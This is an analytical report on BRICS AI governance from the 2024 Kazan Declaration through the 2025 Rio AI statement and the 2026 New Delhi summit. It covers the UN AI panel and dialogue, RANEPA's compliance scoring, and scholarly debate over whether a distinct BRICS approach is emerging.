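Consultations on the two institutions that came out of the compact began on 17 January 2025, according to the United Nations' *Pacto Digital Global*. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations, and on 26 August the Assembly adopted the terms of reference in resolution 79/325. It did so without a vote, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2025), so Russia did not force one, although it had dissociated itself from the compact.

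Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains that the dialogue is for discussion, and that its co-chairs summarise the results instead of negotiating a binding text. UN member states launched it on 25 September 2025, according to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*. El Salvador and Estonia later became its co-chairs.

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members for three years. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and the list passed 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Russia and China voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). No BRICS member opposed the appointments or abstained,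 though some may have missed the vote.

Russia and the United States had in effect reversed positions. In October 2024, the US representative told the Assembly that the country was "pleased to have joined consensus" on the Pact. In February 2026, under a different administration, the United States called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Russia had objected to the compact in 2024 but now voted to appoint the panel that governments had promised in it. The vote did not withdraw its earlier objections, which concerned other parts of the Pact and the compact.

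BRICS members also have nationals on the panel. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists Iran, Russia, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates among the experts' countries, and UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel* reports that an Indian professor was appointed. The experts serve in a personal capacity, but Ukraine had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia nominated, citing the expert's links to Russian state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank.

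At the February meeting, China and Iran pressed for the development agenda that BRICS leaders had supported at Kazan. China's representative wanted the panel to treat capacity building as a "core issue", and Iran's said the panel must listen to developing countries. The panel launched a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to the Indian news site Onmanorama (2026), and is due to publish a report every year.

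## What came of the AI provisions after Kazan?

In July 2025, less than nine months after Kazan, BRICS leaders adopted a separate statement on AI governance that was far longer than the three Kazan paragraphs. They gave the UN a central role and restored some points they had left out in 2024. Practical cooperation moved more slowly. China opened a centre for AI cooperation, but there is little sign of work by the BIFN study group, and Russia's BRICS negotiator said in late 2025 that the bloc still had no common AI rules. A Russian state academy nevertheless gave every member the top score for carrying out Kazan's main commitment on AI.

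### Full marks for all nine members

Researchers at RANEPA, the Russian Presidential Academy of National Economy and Public Administration, have tracked BRICS commitments since the 2011 summit, for many years with a team at the University of Toronto. The two teams have worked separately since the 2023 cycle, citing "legal uncertainties", and now publish independent reports using the same method.

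*RANEPA's 2024 BRICS Kazan Final Compliance Report* (Ignatov, Popova and colleagues, 2025) counted 250 commitments made at Kazan, almost twice the 129 made the year before. It assessed eight of them, including the commitment in paragraph 77 to encourage dialogue on AI, using public information on what each government did between 25 October 2024 and 21 May 2025.

A member receives +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or unfinished work, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the commitment. The researchers convert each score to a percentage by adding 1 and multiplying by 50, so a 0 becomes 50 percent. All nine members received +1 on AI, or 100 percent, while digital commitments had averaged 76 percent from 2011 to 2023. The rise is weak evidence that members made more effort, because the researchers assess different commitments from year to year and some are easier to meet.

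For full marks on AI, a government had to pass three tests:

1. It had to promote dialogue on AI within BRICS, for instance through agreements, joint bodies or events with officials from other members. Purely national action counted only towards partial compliance.
2. It had to act against at least one of the four risks in paragraph 77, such as misinformation or privacy leakage.
3. It had to use AI for development, especially in developing countries. Since most BRICS members are themselves developing countries, domestic programmes counted here.

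Russia's entry has three items. In January 2025 its digital ministry extended a programme of free technology courses for school pupils, which includes lessons on robotics and AI. In February the government opened a third round of funding for AI research centres, with up to 336 million roubles (about $4 million) per centre. The third item is a BRICS meeting on 21 March 2025. The courses and the research funding could pass the development test, and the meeting could pass the dialogue test, but none of the items clearly concerns any of the four risks.

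India's entry has the same gap. It covers a planned AI training centre in the state of Haryana, an agreement with Indonesia to cooperate more on AI and other digital technology, and the meeting of 21 March. Ignatov and colleagues conclude only that India "took action to advance the intra-BRICS dialogue", which addresses only one of the three tests, but they still give India +1.

Applying the second test strictly would lower the result considerably. The entries for Russia, India, South Africa, the United Arab Emirates, Iran and Ethiopia list no clear action against the four risks, unless talking about "control over data" at the March meeting counts as protecting privacy. If those six governments had received 0, the average would have been 67 percent, below the long-run figure for digital commitments. Ethiopia's score is 0, for partial compliance, in the heading of its entry but +1 in the entry's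 last line and in the summary table. If Ethiopia alone had received 0, the group's score would have been 94 percent.

The meeting of 21 March appears in all nine entries. Officials preparing for a May meeting of industry ministers discussed "sovereign AI ecosystems" suited to national languages and conditions. For Russia, South Africa, Egypt and Ethiopia, it is the only listed item that involved another BRICS member. Much of the evidence that members talked to each other about AI therefore comes from this one preparatory meeting.

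### Did the declaration cause any of this?

The score can't show that the Kazan Declaration led governments to act, because Ignatov and colleagues record what governments did after the summit but do not estimate what they would have done without it. Several of the listed actions continued earlier work. The AI bill that Brazil's Senate approved in December 2024 dates from 2023, Egypt's AI strategy of January 2025 was a second edition, and the Emirates were enrolling the sixth cohort of a training programme. None of the nine entries cites a government that gave the declaration as its reason for acting.

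Better evidence would be a budget line, a new joint body or a change of policy that officials tied to the Kazan text. Such evidence is unlikely because the leaders only encouraged members to talk in paragraph 77. They named reducing risks as a purpose of the talks, and RANEPA turned it into a separate duty. But the researchers set no test for the leaders' most ambitious aim, an effective global governance framework, so a member could score 100 percent without bringing one any closer.

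RANEPA is a Russian state institution judging a summit that Russia hosted, and it scored Russia and China highest across the eight commitments, at 94 percent each. But the researchers gave Egypt and Iran 69 percent, and they gave Russia only a 0 on food trade. The AI score is weak more because the researchers applied their tests loosely than because of any obvious favour to Russia.

### The study group, the Chinese centre and the Russian alliance

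BIFN's AI study group, the Kazan Declaration's channel for consultations, had not started work when the summit met. Jiang's team at Fudan University wrote in July 2026 that BIFN had established an "AI Research Group" to study algorithms, standards and uses of AI and to do joint research. They traced its mandate to the sixth and seventh meetings of BRICS communications ministers, well before Kazan, and described its tasks without citing any results. The RANEPA researchers treated joint BRICS bodies as good evidence of dialogue, yet they mentioned neither BIFN nor its study group in any of the nine AI entries. The group may have met without publicity, but there is no good evidence that members came to consult each other on AI through it.

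China's centre has done more. According to Jiang's team, the China-BRICS Artificial Intelligence Development and Cooperation Center was launched on 19 July 2024, three months before the summit. It held its inauguration in Shanghai on 3 January 2025 and opened a platform there to match companies, transfer technology and train people. Xi Jinping had presented the centre to the other leaders at Kazan as part of a plan for "a BRICS committed to innovation", according to Tracking People's Daily's *BRICS Summit Special*, a newsletter on the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper. The centre is a Chinese project open to BRICS partners. The leaders did not mention it in their declaration, so its opening did not result from the Kazan text.

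Vladimir Putin described a more ambitious purpose for Russia's proposed alliance than the communications ministers had. The ministers had described a platform for private companies. Putin told the leaders that the alliance's goal was to regulate AI technologies and prevent their illegal use, and he invited other countries to join the code of ethics that Russian businesses had adopted. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, supported the proposal on AI, according to Tracking People's Daily. Yet the alliance appears in neither the Kazan Declaration nor the Rio statement on AI, so BRICS leaders did not adopt it as a joint regulator in either text. The RANEPA researchers also left it out and credited Russia with school courses instead, but this omission proves little because they also left out the inauguration of the Chinese centre, which fell within the period they assessed.

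### From Kazan to Rio

BRICS leaders gave AI much more prominence at their Rio de Janeiro summit in July 2025. In paragraph 4 of their main declaration, they presented their statement on AI as one of three major initiatives, alongside a framework on climate finance and a partnership against diseases linked to poverty and social conditions.

| Subject | Kazan Declaration, October 2024 | Rio AI statement, July 2025 |
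|---|---|---|
| UN's role in AI | "An important role" | "Central", with support for the new UN panel and dialogue |
| Access to AI | BRICS cooperation on capacity building | A right of all countries to develop and use AI; easier access to technology and finance |
| Data | Fair governance and a share in the benefits of data | Fair governance and safe access to good data |
| Risks | Malicious use, misinformation, privacy leakage, prejudice and discrimination | The same concerns, plus job losses, environmental costs, overreliance on AI and others |
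| Human control | A "human-centred" approach | "Ultimate authority and oversight from humans" |
| Companies and civil society | No role in the AI paragraphs | Close cooperation, with governments in the lead |
| Military AI | Not mentioned | Explicitly excluded |
| BIFN study group | Named as a channel for consultations | Not mentioned |

The wording on the UN's role changed most. In Kazan, BRICS leaders described the UN as having "an important role". Whatever the reason for that wording, no member blocked stronger language the following year. In the AI statement, the leaders wrote that fragmentation and duplication of AI governance "must be avoided at all costs", and they wanted to strengthen international governance through the UN system. Members had been moving in this direction since that spring. In April, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, urged BRICS countries to promote the Global Digital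 Compact within the UN, according to Ignatov and colleagues. CADE's *AI governance takes center stage as BRICS ministers sign new declaration* reported that the foreign ministers also called for an inclusive framework led by the UN.

The Rio leaders also brought back ideas from the ministers' Innopolis declaration of September 2024. They restored, in similar words, the equal right to develop and use AI, which the Kazan text had omitted. They tied this right more closely to sovereignty than the ministers had, saying that each country should be able to set its own rules, build its own technology and protect its own data. They also returned to the ministers' concerns about employment and called for the protection of workers' rights and wellbeing.

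The leaders kept the Kazan Declaration's sentence on fair data governance but dropped its call to share the "monetary and non-monetary benefits of data" with developing countries. They wrote instead about safe access to quality data and cited members' commitments under a BRICS Data Economy Governance Understanding. They mentioned payment only in connection with intellectual property, where they wanted protection against unauthorised use of copyrighted work by AI, with "fair remuneration mechanisms". These measures would help authors and publishers in any country, whereas the sharing called for at Kazan was meant to benefit developing countries.

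The leaders said more about safety than at Kazan. They called for independent audits of bias, transparency about AI models' inputs and outputs, and designs that make misuse easier to detect. They also devoted a paragraph to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. They said they feared that a few actors would control AGI, which could deepen inequality and make other countries dependent on those actors. They asked for ethical development and responsible deployment, but did not discuss the risk of people losing control of AGI.

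The statement is a detailed set of voluntary guidelines. Governments may apply them through national law or international frameworks, and the leaders set no deadline, budget or reporting procedure. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called the statement "a positive step" and asked for global standards to verify the authenticity of digital content, according to PMIndia's *PM's statement during the BRICS session*. In the statement, the leaders were less specific about fake content and supported detection tools, digital literacy and clear ethical rules.

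### No common rules, and a return to "opportunities"

By mid-December 2025 no common BRICS rules on AI had taken shape, according to Sergey Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister and BRICS sherpa. He called the Rio statement a milestone but said it was too early to speak of a unified framework, Digital Watch's *AI governance talks deepen as BRICS aligns national approaches* reports. Members were aligning national positions and principles and supported a central coordinating role for the UN. Ryabkov had every reason to present the group's work favourably, so his admission carries some weight.

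The New Delhi Declaration of 12 September 2026 has 140 paragraphs, according to Sputnik Türkiye's *140 maddelik BRICS sonuç bildirgesinin tam metni* (2026). A summary by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, has one sentence on AI, in which the leaders recognised its "immense opportunities" for economic growth and sustainable development. The opening of Kazan's paragraph 78 similarly mentioned new opportunities for socioeconomic development. In the text published by El Ciudadano, the leaders reaffirmed the UN's "central role" in the international system as a whole. They had used the same phrase at Kazan while giving the UN only "an important role" in AI, so it does not by itself confirm the stronger position they took at Rio.

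Equal access has remained the group's most consistent theme. IANS's *BRICS meet backs agenda for sustainable growth, equitable access to AI* (2026) reported that representatives of BRICS parliaments backed equitable access to AI for the Global South, a loose term for developing countries, in October 2026. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, made a larger claim for the group in an article published the day after the New Delhi Declaration, headlined *BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules* (2026). China chairs the group in 2027 and will then have a chance to propose such rules.

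### Is a shared BRICS approach emerging?

In *Political and Legal Aspects of BRICS Cooperation*, Agonnoude, Glebov and Maslov (2026) argue that BRICS is building a third model of AI governance, between the European Union's strict regulation and the more market-led approach of the United States. They base it on "overlapping consensus", a concept from the philosopher John Rawls. In their version, governments agree on general principles because each can interpret them to suit its own interests. China and Russia can take "inclusiveness" to mean access to advanced chips despite sanctions. India can take "fairness" to mean technology for its own AI industry, while Brazil and South Africa think first of ethics and human rights.

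On this view, BRICS members aim to agree on principles and then promote them together at the UN and in other international bodies, where governments negotiate the rules that matter, so the lack of common BRICS rules is not a failure. The best evidence for this view is that, within nine months, governments with very different political systems went from a few sentences on AI in Kazan to a detailed common position in Rio, and agreed to pursue it at the UN.

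The word counts that Agonnoude and colleagues offer in support are much weaker. They counted references to sovereignty, inclusiveness and fairness in the six summit declarations from 2020 to 2025, separated those made in a technological context, and concluded that BRICS has carried the language of sovereignty over into technology. But they found only four technological references to sovereignty, one in 2021, one in 2024 and two in 2025. One of the two in 2025 concerns satellites. The 2024 reference, from Kazan, is in the paragraph on ICT security, not in the AI paragraphs. Of the four technological references to inclusiveness they found in the Kazan declaration, one is about the energy transition and another about tax.

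They also attribute to the Rio AI statement a phrase about countering "discriminatory and unilateral restrictions", which they read as aimed at the United States and its allies. The phrase does not appear in the English text, where the leaders wrote more mildly about avoiding barriers to AI development and supply chains, and about access to "critical components". That wording could be read as a complaint about chip controls, but the leaders did not say who was responsible.

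Jiang's team give different evidence of convergence. All eleven countries they count as members have published a national AI strategy or policy, beginning with China and the United Arab Emirates in 2017. Members have passed or are preparing data protection laws, and their ethical guidelines generally cover fairness, transparency and safety. This gives officials a shared vocabulary and similar problems to discuss. However, governments in Europe and North America endorse many of the same principles, so the overlap doesn't show a distinct BRICS model.

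The strongest evidence for the opposite reading, that BRICS has used general wording to cover divergent laws and interests, is in members' national policies. Agonnoude and colleagues themselves describe strict Chinese regulation with control of content, light Indian regulation to encourage start-ups, and a Brazilian approach centred on human rights. Russia wants to replace foreign technology with its own, while India has budgeted about $1.25 billion for a national AI programme that includes buying chips from the US company NVIDIA, and its government runs joint laboratories with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Jiang's team. Russia also requires companies to collect and store citizens' personal data at home first and to get approval before sending it abroad, whereas India allows transfers under certain conditions. The Fudan team devote a chapter to such divisions, including members'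 different views of the UN and of digital sovereignty.

Defenders of the shared approach can fairly answer comparisons with the European Union by saying that BRICS never tried to harmonise national laws. The Rio leaders explicitly supported each country's right to make its own rules, and governments with different domestic rules can still take a common position at the UN. But this doesn't explain why practical cooperation is still so limited. Agonnoude and colleagues concede that a gap remains between the group's declarations and real mechanisms of cooperation. They recommend measures including a platform for aligning standards, faster mutual recognition of certificates and a joint language model for the Global South.

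Some of the more concrete work involves only Russia and China. In September 2025 they set up a working group on AI to make their systems compatible, coordinate research on language models and test cross-border uses. In February 2026 Russia backed a Chinese plan for a world organisation for AI cooperation. Agonnoude and colleagues present this as a step from BRICS coordination towards new global institutions. But a plan that two members support is not yet a BRICS position, and another organisation could create the duplication that the leaders warned against at Rio. India may be hard to persuade. At Kazan, Modi called for global regulations for "safe and secure AI", but cautioned that BRICS must not be seen as trying to replace global institutions.
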